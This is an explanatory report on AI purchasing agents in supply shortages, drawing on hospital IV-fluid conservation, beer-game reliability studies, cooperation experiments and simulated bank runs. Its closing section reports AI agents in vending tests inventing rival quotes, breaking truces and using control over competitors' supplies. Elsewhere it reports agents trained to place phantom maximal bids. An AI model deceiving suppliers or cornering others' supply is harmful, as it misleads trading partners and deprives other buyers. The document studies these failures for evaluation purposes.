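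So hospitals had to use less IV fluid. In *Letter to Health Care Leaders and Stakeholders on Impacts of Hurricane Helene*, Becerra, then the US health secretary, asked even those with normal supplies to conserve fluids. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave water or Gatorade to patients who were well enough to drink, according to Axios' *Hospitals face IV shortages driven by hurricane* (2024).

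The best figures come from *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15,847 admissions to the University of Utah Hospital before and after conservation began. Staff removed intravenous fluids from the default selections on electronic order forms and added an alert for patients who could eat and drink. The labour ward cut its standard drip rate from 125 to 50 millilitres an hour. Average use fell by 36%, from 5.5 bags per admission to 3.5. Death rates did not change significantly and patients went home about half a day sooner, but the odds of acute kidney injury rose by about 10%. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes that autumn may explain part of these results.

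In Gorgens and colleagues' survey, hospitals cut their use by 40% on average. Only 17 of the 200 experts they contacted replied, mostly from large urban hospitals, so the average is rough. Five of the 17 hospitals cancelled elective operations, and none cancelled urgent ones. But *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use* reports that new conservation guidelines at several hospitals did not lower use among critically ill children, perhaps because these patients had fewer alternatives.

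A hospital with one week's stock that receives 40% of its normal supply runs out in about 12 days if it changes nothing. If it cuts its use by 40%, the stock lasts five weeks. Once Baxter raised its allocation to 60% of normal, a hospital that had made this cut would have received as much as it used.

In the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *ASHP guidelines on managing drug product shortages*, Fox and McLaughlin (2018) advise hospitals not to stockpile a drug or its substitutes when they expect a shortage. They warn that stockpiling can drain the supply chain and take drugs from hospitals whose patients need them. They add that it may not help the hospital that does it. The supply chain may hold several months' stock, so the manufacturer may solve the problem before any hospital notices. Suppliers also often divide scarce drugs by past use, so a hospital's sudden large order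 usually doesn't get it a bigger share.

Many hospitals hoard anyway. In a survey published in 2019, 81% of hospital pharmacy managers had experienced hoarding, according to UChicago Medicine's *Drug shortages*. Curtis Haas, director of pharmacy at the University of Rochester's health system, admitted in Pharmacy Times' *Better (and Faster) Hoarding Wins* (2020) that the team there had become "really fast and good hoarders". After news of a swine flu outbreak in China, Rochester stocked up on heparin, a blood thinner. Months later it had plenty, while another large hospital was discussing whether to cancel heart operations because it lacked the drug.

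Rochester's purchase succeeded because it came before the suppliers limited orders. Allocating stock by past use removes the reward for a large order only once the supplier starts doing it. Purchasing agents that read the news all day would be even quicker than Haas's team, so suppliers that expect to deal with them should start allocating stock at the first credible warning.

Allocating supplies by past use can also penalize restraint. If a supplier kept updating its records during the shortage, a hospital that cut its orders by 36% would get a smaller share of later deliveries. The supplier can avoid this by basing shares on a period before the shortage. Before cutting its client's orders, an agent should ask which period the supplier uses.

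### When waiting helps someone else

Deferring costs the client something, so it is worth doing only if the good is likely to reach someone who needs it more. If the agent gives the client and strangers equal weight, it should defer when

q × loss to a buyer who would go without > client's expected loss from waiting

where q is the chance that the pack reaches such a buyer. Suppose going without costs $20, and a client with two weeks' supply at home risks an expected loss of $2 by waiting. Deferring then does more good than harm if q is above 10%. For a client who is almost out and risks $15, q would have to be above 75%. An agent that counts its client's losses three times as heavily would defer for the first client if q were above 30%, and never for the second.

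The value of q depends on who else is buying. Suppose 70 packs remain, 80 shoppers need one each, and 10 stockpilers with plenty at home want six each. Together they want 140 packs. If chance decides which requests succeed, a pack the agent leaves has a 57% chance of reaching someone who needs it. If resellers with fast software take everything that remains, the chance is close to zero, and the pack the client gave up goes to a reseller.

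If the seller limits each household to one pack, the same shoppers want 90 packs, and the chance that a pack left behind goes to someone in need rises to 89%. The agent doesn't have to trust stockpilers to hold back, because the shop stops them from buying more than one.

Passing goods directly to a buyer who needs them works better still, because the giver knows where they went. Three of the 17 hospitals in Gorgens and colleagues' survey gave fluids to a neighbour during the shortage, and two had to ask for some. A purchasing agent could identify the surplus and draft the offer, but a pharmacist should decide whether the hospital can spare it.

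Haas suggested another solution: "I will promise to stop hoarding if you promise to stop hoarding." A conditional promise like this protects a scrupulous buyer from being the only one to hold back. But once the others have stopped, a hospital that secretly keeps hoarding gains even more, so the promise needs a check, such as regular figures from the supplier that compare total orders with past use. If the figures show that others have broken the promise, an agent should go back to buying what its client needs. It should not hoard in return, because one misread figure could then start a panic.

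Between competing firms, such a promise could also break competition law, so a limit set by the supplier is safer.

In a *shared queue*, an agent can defer without giving up its client's claim. A client with ten days' supply lets someone with one day's supply go first and keeps the next place. If the next delivery comes on time, the client loses almost nothing. The queue's operator has to limit each household to one place and check claims about stock against past purchases, or agents will learn to falsely claim that their clients have run out. No study appears to have measured how often a deferred purchase reaches a needier buyer, so the case for deferring rests mainly on such reasoning and on the experience of hospitals.

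### A policy in four stages

An agent's rules should change as supply changes. For example, a clinic might use 100 bags of saline a week, 40 of them for urgent care, and sometimes get its deliveries a week late.

While saline is plentiful, the agent builds a reserve of 100 bags to cover a late delivery. It does this by ordering 110 bags a week for ten weeks, which its supplier hardly notices, and the clinic uses the oldest bags first. This stage doesn't help clients who can't afford a reserve or have no room for one. O'Connell and colleagues found that before the 2020 lockdown, British households in the highest socio-economic group increased their purchases of the affected products by 54%, compared with 33% in the lowest. Clients without a reserve will enter the shortage with the least protection, and they are also expected to hold back in the later stages.

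When a warning comes, the agent checks whether the threatened factory supplies the clinic. If it doesn't, the agent orders as usual. If it does, and there is a 30% chance the factory will close for a week, the expected loss is 30 bags. The clinic's reserve already covers that, so the agent adds nothing to its order. A clinic with only 10 bags in reserve might add 15, half the expected loss, because buffers of about that proportion did best in the typhoon test.

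At this stage, the agent needs to know where the client's goods come from, but buyers often don't have this information. Fox and McLaughlin write that American drug companies did not have to tell buyers which factory made a product. An agent that doesn't know should ask the supplier and, if it gets no answer, rely on the reserve it built earlier.

The shortage stage begins when suppliers limit orders or deliver only part of them, and news stories alone should not trigger it. Suppose the supplier cuts the clinic to 60 bags a week, and its doctors reduce use to 65. The agent orders 65, receives 60 and takes the other 5 from the reserve, which will last 20 weeks at that rate. It doesn't try to refill the reserve until supply recovers, and then does so slowly, because a rush to restock could start another shortage.

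During this stage the agent also follows some fixed rules:

- It places no duplicate orders. If it splits an order between suppliers, the parts add up to the clinic's need.
- It uses substitutes that the clinic's doctors have approved, and doesn't stockpile those either.
- It applies a seller's limit to the client as a whole, however many accounts the client has.
- It buys medicines only from established suppliers, as ASHP and the University of Utah's *Small- and Large-Volume Fluid Shortages* (2024) advises hospitals to do.

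These rules depend on an accurate estimate of need. If the clinic's doctors say they still need 100 bags, the agent has little basis for disagreeing. It also can't see what the client buys in person or through another agent, so a client could follow the limits everywhere it buys and still get several times its share.

For critical needs, the agent asks a person before the client runs out. If the clinic needs 80 bags for urgent care to last until its next confirmed delivery in two weeks, the agent alerts a pharmacist before the stock falls to 80. It should report the stock, the urgent use and the delivery date, and list options such as a substitute, a loan from a neighbour or a request for a larger allocation. Just asking "Approve 200 more bags?" would encourage the pharmacist to agree out of fear.

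In a hospital, a committee should make the harder decisions. Fox and McLaughlin recommend including doctors, nurses, pharmacists, social workers, an ethics representative and a patient representative, and providing a way to appeal the committee's decisions. A household's agent might refer its client to a pharmacist or doctor.

Asking a person can fail because they may be asleep, overworked or as worried as everyone else. If nobody answers in time, the agent should buy enough for urgent use, within the seller's limits, and keep trying to reach someone.

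### What the client can know and change

A client should learn about this policy when it sets up the agent. If the client first hears of the policy during a shortage, the agent has been taking risks on its behalf without permission. Each time the agent buys less than it could, it should tell the client what it didn't buy, how long the current stock will last and how to change the decision. Fox and McLaughlin's guidelines similarly advise hospitals to tell patients when a shortage will delay or compromise their care. A client that isn't told may find less stock than it expected and panic-buy, which could defeat the purpose of buying less.

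The client can always correct the agent's estimate of need, for example if a relative has moved in, or switch the agent off and shop without it. But the client can't have the agent lie to a supplier, place duplicate orders or open extra accounts to get around a limit.

The difficult case is a client who admits to having enough and wants six weeks' supply anyway. For a good such as flour, which most people can manage without for a while, the agent should explain that others are going short and then buy what the client asks for, within the shop's limit. For insulin or infant formula, it should refuse to buy more than the client needs and tell the client immediately, so that they can decide whether to buy the rest in person. But a client who has been refused can claim to have a larger family, and the agent usually cannot check.

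## Training and order limits that curb over-ordering

Clear instructions don't guarantee steady orders. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language-model agents play the same beer game 30 times and found that some games were very expensive even though the average cost was low. Retraining the model and capping its spending both worked as remedies. But companies in the beer game never compete for the same stock, so these results don't show whether either remedy would stop an agent from taking goods that other buyers need.

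### Identical games that end differently

Most of the reliability tests used Qwen-3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a copy running each of the four companies. Customer demand, prompts and rules were the same in every game, so a consistent buyer would have placed nearly the same orders each time. But the cost of a 25-week game varied, averaging 1,585 across 30 games and reaching 2,847 in the worst. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644.

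Long and colleagues call this pattern *agent bullwhip*. The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares orders from week to week within one game, while agent bullwhip compares the same week across repeated games. The differences between games grow from the retailer up to the factory, and from earlier weeks to later ones. For a given week, the growth from one company to its supplier is

variance of the supplier's order across games ÷ variance of the company's order across games

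Suppose that in week 15 of three identical games the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variances are about 0.67 and 10.67, so the variance grows 16-fold from retailer to wholesaler.

The differences persist because each order changes the stock that later decisions start from. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases a week, orders still diverged, so changes in demand can't be the only cause.

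In their simplified mathematical model, a small inconsistency can grow quickly. Each company follows an order-up-to rule but adds a random error to its target. If the target covers four weeks of forecast sales and the forecast gives the latest order a weight of one fifth, each step up the chain multiplies the variance by at least 3.3. The factory's orders then have at least 103 times the variance of a single company's error.

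Other tests have found steadier agents. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested had much lower order variance than human players.

### Why voting didn't help

A standard remedy for an inconsistent model is to ask it the same question several times and use the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers per order and then with 100. The games still diverged, and some orders remained extreme.

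They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy, because it overreacts to unfilled orders and neglects goods on the way. If most of the answers leave out the 8 units already coming, the vote will settle on 14 instead of 6. This explains high costs better than differences between games, since a model that always made the same mistake would be consistent. Near-ties may explain the rest of the differences, because if 10 and 14 get about the same number of votes, the winner can change from game to game, and the supply chain then amplifies the change. In the simplified model, even if voting removed 90% of the variance in each company's error, the factory's orders would still have ten times the variance of the original error.

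### Training one model for four companies

Long and colleagues then retrained Qwen with *group relative policy optimization*, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. It works as follows:

1. Copies of the model play a group of complete games with randomly generated customer demand.
2. For each order, the training program adds up the costs from that week to the end of the game.
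3. It compares this sum with the same company's sum from the same week in the other games.
4. It makes orders that led to lower costs than the group average more likely, and those that led to higher costs less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.
5. It combines the adjustments from all four companies into one update of the shared model, and a new group of games begins.

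Suppose the wholesaler's costs from week 5 onward are 200, 240, 260 and 300 in four games. The average is 250 and the standard deviation is about 36. The week 5 order in the cheapest game scores (250 − 200) ÷ 36, or about 1.4, and the one in the most expensive game scores about −1.4. A single comparison is weak evidence, because the costly mistake may have come in week 9, but over many games, good week 5 orders will tend to score better than bad ones.

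After training, each company runs its own copy of the model and sees only its own stock and orders. Long and colleagues tested these copies on the standard game, in which demand rises from four cases to eight. In the table, variation is the standard deviation of a game's cost as a share of the mean cost. The second row uses the spending cap described below, and its costs come from the percentage reductions the researchers report.

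| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Variation | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with a spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40% and the highest cost by more than half. Every company ordered fewer than 100 cases each week, even without a cap.

The comparison with people is less reliable. Long and colleagues report an average cost of 6,739 for student teams in the 25-week game, but that average covers only six teams, two of which had very high costs. The median team's cost was about 3,530, and the best team's was 1,582.5, almost exactly the average for untrained Qwen.

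### Shared learning or a shared goal?

Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four companies, using only that company's costs. Together, these models did worse than untrained Qwen, and extreme orders still appeared in the later weeks. The researchers conclude that firms cannot learn to coordinate from their local costs alone.

But the best version of the shared model was also rewarded for lowering each company's own costs. Long and colleagues found that rewarding it for lowering the whole chain's costs worked less well.

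| | Reward: own company's costs | Reward: whole chain's costs |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Best result | Less good |
| Four separate models | Worse than no training | Not tested |

The results therefore don't show that a system-wide reward is necessary. Sharing one model may matter more. A shared model gets four times as much experience, from every position in the chain, and its trading partners all follow the same policy, whereas a separate model has to adapt to three others that are changing at the same time. A reward based on the whole chain's costs may also be a poor measure of each order, because a good order by the retailer scores badly if the factory makes an expensive mistake. Training four separate models on the whole chain's costs would help to show whether the reward or the shared model matters more.

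Independent firms rarely share their costs, and Long and colleagues treat access to system-wide costs as a main obstacle to shared training. But their training games used invented demand and simulated costs, so a software provider could run similar games without seeing any client's accounts. Trading partners are a bigger difficulty. All four companies in the tests used the trained model, but a wholesaler that buys it may have to supply a retailer whose orders come from a person or an untrained agent.

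### What a spending cap can and cannot do

The cap limited each agent's total spending to twice the value of total customer demand. If a case costs 1 and customers buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, each company can spend 368. The cap reduced untrained Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. In a 20-week version of the game, a spending cap reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. A cap also works with models that customers aren't allowed to retrain. Adding one to the trained Qwen brought only a small further gain.

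Rewording the prompt was less reliable. When Long and colleagues replaced the goal of minimizing total costs with a more specific formula, costs fell by 44% for the older GPT-4o mini. They describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but their figures show costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini. Telling agents the current customer demand helped every model, while information about stock and goods on the way helped little and often made the swings worse. So Sonnet's errors in the typhoon test may not disappear if the prompt includes the result of the sum.

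Under a total budget, an agent could still order 300 cases in one panicky week and have almost nothing left for the rest of the game. A weekly limit would prevent that, but a tight one can block a sensible order. In the typhoon test, an importer that sold 4 units a day had two days to buy 6 extra. A daily cap of twice normal sales allows 8 extra units over the two days, while a cap of one and a half times normal sales allows only 4.

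The researchers also knew total demand in advance, but a real firm has to estimate it. Suppose a clinic uses 100 bags of saline a week and caps its agent's orders at 200 a week. If an outbreak raises its need to 300, the cap leaves it 100 bags short every week. A cap in dollars also tightens when prices rise. If the price doubles, a budget for 200 bags buys only 100.

One solution is to recalculate the cap from the client's recent use. The cap should not depend on the orders the client receives, because a wholesaler's cap would then rise whenever its retailers panicked. When an order exceeds the cap, the software can hold the excess and ask a person about it. It should also log such orders to help the firm see whether its agent is over-ordering or its cap is too low. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain run by language-model agents, a rule engine blocks and logs every attempted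 violation.

Even a well-chosen cap takes only the individual client into account, so it would not stop many households from each buying a spare, just as a shop's limit of two packs would not.

### How models treat a shared supply

Experiments with shared resources more closely resemble competition between buyers. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a test platform where several language-model agents repeatedly harvest a resource that grows back. All but the most powerful models exhausted the resource, and even the best one sustained it in fewer than 54% of games. Agents did better when they could talk to each other. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that told agents how much each could take before the resource would shrink. A purchasing agent could get similar guidance, but only if someone knows the total stock and the number of buyers.

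In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied when restraint breaks down. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user with a solar-style daytime surplus, a private battery and access to a shared reserve. Each copy's goal was to keep its own power on. The copies could not communicate, but they had information that heavy use of the reserve could reduce later supply for everyone. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round to cover what they could not supply themselves.

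When the reserve could replace at least that much, all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept it at a healthy level. When it could replace at most 9.2 kilowatt-hours, they emptied it in 29 of 30 games, although they could have switched off some of their flexible use. The models bore the consequences themselves, with more than 93% of the backup power they had to take from the grid coming in the second half of the game.

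Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish users who gave enough weight to later rounds would have preserved the reserve, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The models may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A purchasing agent could learn the same mistake if its training reward covered only this week's stock. The best version of Long and colleagues' training avoids this by scoring each order on all later costs.

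The reserve refills more slowly when it is nearly empty, whereas a shop's next delivery doesn't usually depend on how many packs are left. Draining the reserve therefore does more lasting damage than emptying a shop's shelves.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Models that reason at length before they answer are generally better at the beer game. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the supply chain's costs by 70%. But being better at avoiding waste doesn't necessarily make an agent more willing to give something up for others.

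Researchers often study that willingness with a *public goods game*, in which players can keep their money or put it into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players share a pot that doubles, so each dollar a player gives returns 50 cents to that player but earns the group two dollars. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Over ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. Contributions dropped even more with Google's reasoning model, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 99 times without extended reasoning and 93 times with it.

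*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in a 15-round game where players could also pay to punish or reward each other. Out of 20 tokens a round, GPT-4o gave 13.7 on average and o1-mini gave 5.4. However, o3-mini gave more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. In the energy experiment, more effort greatly reduced the drain for Gemini but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

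Newer results suggest that a model's cooperation depends more on which company trained it than on how much it reasons. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found that the developer predicted cooperation better than size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Between generations, it fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% among Google's models. A firm that updates its agent's model could therefore get a much less cooperative buyer without changing its instructions.

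Cooperation can also depend on the other player. The reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) responded mainly to their partner's strategy, and always cooperated when both players' interests matched. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds of Affonso's repeated game but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Strangers who buy from the same shop are in a similar position, since they seldom know who took the last pack and so can rarely retaliate.

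### What happens when agents train for themselves

Reinforcement learning can remove whatever restraint a model starts with. *CoopEval* (2026) notes that learning in one-off dilemmas tends to lead to selfish play, because it often brings a higher reward whatever the others do. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found the same result in repeated two-player games when each agent trained only on its own reward. One of its games divides items in proportion to the players' bids, much as a supplier might divide scarce stock in proportion to orders. The agents learned to bid the maximum for every item, even those they valued less, which amounts to placing phantom orders.

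A second game shows how much agents lose by asking for too much. In each round, two agents divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, and which agent values them more changes from round to round. If both always bid for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points a round. If the agent that values the coins more always gets all ten, both average 50. Piche and colleagues compared agents trained on their own points, agents trained on both players' combined points, and agents trained with a method that encourages them to return good or bad treatment.

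| Pairing | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Own points, own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Added points, added points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Added points, own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal, reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal, own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents that counted both players' points did almost perfectly with each other, but a selfish agent took advantage of them. The reciprocal agents earned a little less with each other but lost much less to a selfish partner. The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed completely with a model from another family.

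Reciprocity also suits two players better than a crowded market, where hoarding in return would mostly hurt buyers that did nothing wrong.

### A reward that counts other people's losses

An agent's training could take other buyers into account without treating them as the client's equals:

reward = client's gain − w × others' expected loss

Here w is the weight on other people's losses. At zero the agent ignores them, and at one it counts them as heavily as the client's. Suppose a spare pack is worth $1 to the client, and there is a 20% chance that it would otherwise go to someone who would lose $20 without it. Buying the spare then causes others an expected loss of $4, so the agent's reward is 1 − 4w. An agent with w = 0.2 buys it, but one with w above 0.25 does not.

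The table applies the same rule to other purchases. In the severe shortage, the client has a 50% risk of going without next week, and a pack left behind has an 80% chance of reaching someone in need.

| Purchase | Client's gain | Others' expected loss | Agent buys if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare, while shops can easily restock | $1 | $0 | any weight |
| Spare, mild shortage | $1 | $4 | 0.25 |
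| Spare, severe shortage | $9 | $16 | 0.56 |
| Pack the client needs now, severe shortage | $20 | $16 | 1.25 |

An agent that weighs everyone equally still buys the pack its client needs. An agent that gives other people 0.3 times the weight it gives its client leaves a spare pack on the shelf in a mild shortage but buys it in a severe one, because the client's risk grows faster than the harm to others. Many such agents would start stockpiling just as the shortage became serious, so a limit on how much each can buy would still be useful.

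To train such an agent, developers would need a simulation in which buyers compete for the same stock. The program could measure the harm from a purchase by replaying the week without it. In the earlier example, 30 households buy spares and 20 others go without. If one of the 30 had not bought a spare, only 19 would have gone without, so the program charges that household's agent w × $20. If only nine other households had bought spares, the shop's ten surplus packs would have covered all ten spares, and the charge would be zero.

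Outside the simulation, the agent can't replay the week, so it has to judge scarcity from signs such as purchase limits and partial deliveries. It will misjudge the harm if real shortages differ from the simulated ones. Training can also reward loopholes, so the agent may learn to empty one shop if the simulation counts losses only at another.

### Who sets the weight, and why a firm would accept it

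The choice of weight is a moral one. A weight of zero corresponds to loyalty to the client within the law, a weight of one to weighing everyone's interests equally, and a weight in between resembles loyalty limited by harm to others. A client who sets the weight alone has a reason to choose zero, since other people bear the losses. A provider could set a default for essential goods and explain it to clients when they sign up, but some clients might then switch to a product with a lower weight.

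Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated that kind of competition in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In the simulation, 512 users each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The model wrote a fixed strategy, and users then tended to copy others whose agents had earned more. In a shared-resource game played in groups of four, 56% of users ended up choosing the group-minded instruction, and total earnings were 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, 19% chose it, and earnings were 15% of the way.

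Real clients can't easily compare results, and many people keep the product they have out of habit. The simulated resource was also unusually fragile, since one round of heavy use by everyone permanently destroyed it. Still, a client whose neighbour's agent always finds infant formula will probably ask which agent the neighbour uses.

A firm has the most reason to accept a positive weight when it owns the other buyers. A company with ten hospitals should give equal weight to a patient's loss at any of them, and its agents should not compete for the same saline. Independent hospitals that regularly lend each other supplies may also accept a positive weight, because each can see whether the others return the favour. Such a group is more like Willis and colleagues' groups of four than their groups of 64. The hospitals would need to check competition law before agreeing on a common weight.

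A supplier can also give buyers a reason not to over-order. It could promise a steady share of scarce stock to buyers whose agents don't stockpile during a shortage, and check their orders against past use. A firm might gladly give up the chance of a large order for a reliable smaller one.

Without such an arrangement, a firm that competes with strangers has little to gain from giving its agent a positive weight. Its restraint may just leave more for a rival whose agent has a weight of zero, as the selfish agents gained from the cooperative ones in Piche and colleagues' game. A seller's limit that applies to everyone is more likely to work for these firms.

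## Testing agents for collective failure

A pharmacy checking whether its purchasing agent is safe will probably test it alone, by showing it a warning and comparing its order with what the pharmacy needs. This can catch bad arithmetic, but it can't show whether many agents ordering at once would cause a run on supplies. In the earlier example of 100 households, nobody would have gone short if only one household had bought a spare pack, but when 30 did, 20 others found none left.

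### Fifteen depositors and a sound bank

The closest experiment so far to a run on supplies is a simulated bank run. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave each of 15 copies of a language model a bank deposit. In each of 12 rounds, every agent stated how likely it was to withdraw its money, and a program used that probability to decide at random whether it did. The bank was sound if depositors stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount to pay those who left early. The bank failed in 27 of 35 games, even though no agent had instructions to cause trouble.

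Four of the seven models caused the bank to collapse in all five of their games, while DeepSeek never did. But DeepSeek failed all five games of a similar test, in which lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans. A model that passes one test of collective failure may therefore fail another.

Testing only a small group can also mislead. In Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game, strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded instructions. In groups of 64, they got only halfway from the worst possible result to the best, even when all the instructions were group-minded.

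In Fu and colleagues' lending game, 26 of the 29 failures came before the company's first assets had paid out. In their bank game, letting depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing cut the failure rate from 77% to 26%. Agents outside the coalition were also less likely to withdraw. For a scarce good, the equivalent might be a public count of households whose agents have locked in a limit of one pack. It wouldn't work with every model, since one GPT model still lost all its bank games when coalitions were available.

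The 77% figure is not a forecast for groceries, because selling assets early destroys some of a bank's value, whereas a spare pack stored in a cupboard keeps its value.

### Four companies and a fire

Sara Amar of Bowling Green State University built *MANGO Arena* from a classroom game about running a factory. Language-model agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and its supplier. Customers want about 12 units per period, orders normally take three periods to arrive, and a company loses any sale it can't fill. In half the games, a fire in the fifth of 12 periods destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods.

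Three small models each played six games, covering three random sequences of customer demand with and without the fire. Two fixed rules played the same games. *Pass-through* orders exactly what the company's own customer ordered, and *base-stock* is an order-up-to rule whose target moves with its sales forecast. The table shows average bullwhip ratios, first without the fire and then with it.

| Buyer | Retailer | Factory | Supplier |
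|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Base-stock | 5.8 / 7.1 | 33.2 / 101.0 | 40.9 / 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 / 24.7 | 65.1 / 154.3 | 130.4 / 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 / 8.0 | 10.7 / 54.4 | 52.4 / 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 / 12.1 | 17.1 / 99.4 | 13.1 / 85.4 |

All three models amplified demand, with average ratios from 7 to about 25 for the retailer and from 13 to about 179 for the supplier. The base-stock rule also reached a ratio of 100, so a ratio that high is not by itself a sign of panic. Only DeepSeek amplified demand more than the base-stock rule at every company, with and without the fire.

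Much of the amplification came from ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, even though the game had no per-order fee to justify this. One Luna retailer ordered 24 units in two successive periods, then none, then 12, then none. A supplier that sees only the orders could easily mistake this for panic buying.

Every model filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game, and the averages for the games with the fire round to 100%. The pilot therefore shows how much orders swing, but it provides little evidence about who goes without in a shortage.

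The software blocked orders that exceeded a truckload of 60 units, the company's cash or its production capacity, but the models rarely placed such orders. It blocked one of DeepSeek's 288 decisions, seven of GLM's and one of Luna's, nearly all because the company couldn't pay. In the games with the fire, it blocked orders from the fixed rules more often, three times a game for pass-through and seven for base-stock. Under both rules, the supplier kept ordering production while its plant was shut. Base-stock also placed orders above the truck limit after the fire to reach its target.

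The agents could also post public messages. Most of these contained orders, stock levels or forecasts, which the rules allowed. Amar's keyword search found no proposals for side payments, which the rules forbade, but such a search can miss veiled offers. The agents also had no way to transfer money in the game.

### The same game, played again

In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and eight of Luna's produced no usable answer. DeepSeek's answers had hit a length limit, and Luna had exceeded a cap on requests per minute. The program treated each failure as a decision to order nothing and logged it as a rule violation. This made the models' orders look more erratic than they were.

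Amar now counts failed calls separately. A test of purchasing agents should also report how failed calls affect clients, because a client whose agent doesn't answer gets no delivery. If a scare overloads a provider's servers, thousands of agents could be unable to order during the same hour and then all order at once when service returns.

Fixing the failed calls didn't make the results repeatable. Luna's games with the fire had no failed calls in either round, and Amar reran them with the same prompts and customer demand. For one demand sequence, the factory's bullwhip ratio rose from 6.9 in the first round to 113.4 in the second. For another, the supplier's ratio rose from 8.0 to 134.2, and for the third it fell from 94.2 to 28.0. This is the same pattern as Long and colleagues' agent bullwhip.

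The reruns changed the conclusion about the fire. In the second round, the fire multiplied Luna's average factory ratio by about six, from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first round, the factory ratio was slightly lower with the fire (59.5) than without it (63.6), though failed calls affected the games without the fire. The comparison between DeepSeek and base-stock held in both rounds. Amar did not rerun GLM.

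### How many games are enough

The uncertainty of an average depends on how much the games vary and how many there are:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √number of games

In the second round of games with the fire, Luna's factory ratio averaged 99, with a standard deviation of 42. With three games, the standard error is 42 ÷ √3, or about 24. With so few games, 95% confidence requires a margin of about 4.3 standard errors on each side, so the plausible range is from zero to just over 200. Reducing the standard error to 5 would take (42 ÷ 5)², or about 71 games.

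A standard deviation from three games is a rough estimate. The six games from both rounds have a standard deviation of 45, which would require 81 games for a standard error of 5. Comparing two models takes more games because both averages are uncertain. With a standard deviation of 42, each model would need about 142 games to bring the standard error of the difference down to 5.

Detecting rare disasters requires even larger samples. If 71 games pass without a collapse, the true collapse rate could still be as high as about 4%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of games. A 4% collapse rate might be acceptable for agents buying flour but not for agents buying insulin.

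Cost does not justify running so few games with small models. The whole pilot cost less than $1, so 71 games with one model would cost less than $4.

### What rival agents have done in shared markets

Like the beer game and the typhoon study, *MANGO Arena* is a single chain, so no buyer can take goods that a rival needs.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test from Andon Labs, AI agents each run a vending machine for a simulated year and try to earn more than the others. The machines stand "at the same location", according to the description Futurism quotes, so the agents compete mainly for customers. But some of their behaviour would matter in a shortage.

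TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers. An agent that does this might also exaggerate its client's needs to get a larger share of scarce stock. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Some of those truces were price-fixing deals, which agents shouldn't honour, but the result still suggests that agents might break promises like the one Haas proposed, to stop hoarding if other hospitals do.

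Some models also tried to control their rivals' supply, and a good result for one version doesn't guarantee a good result for the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models used their control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices, but Opus 4.8 did not. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 later planned to make a rival depend on it for stock.

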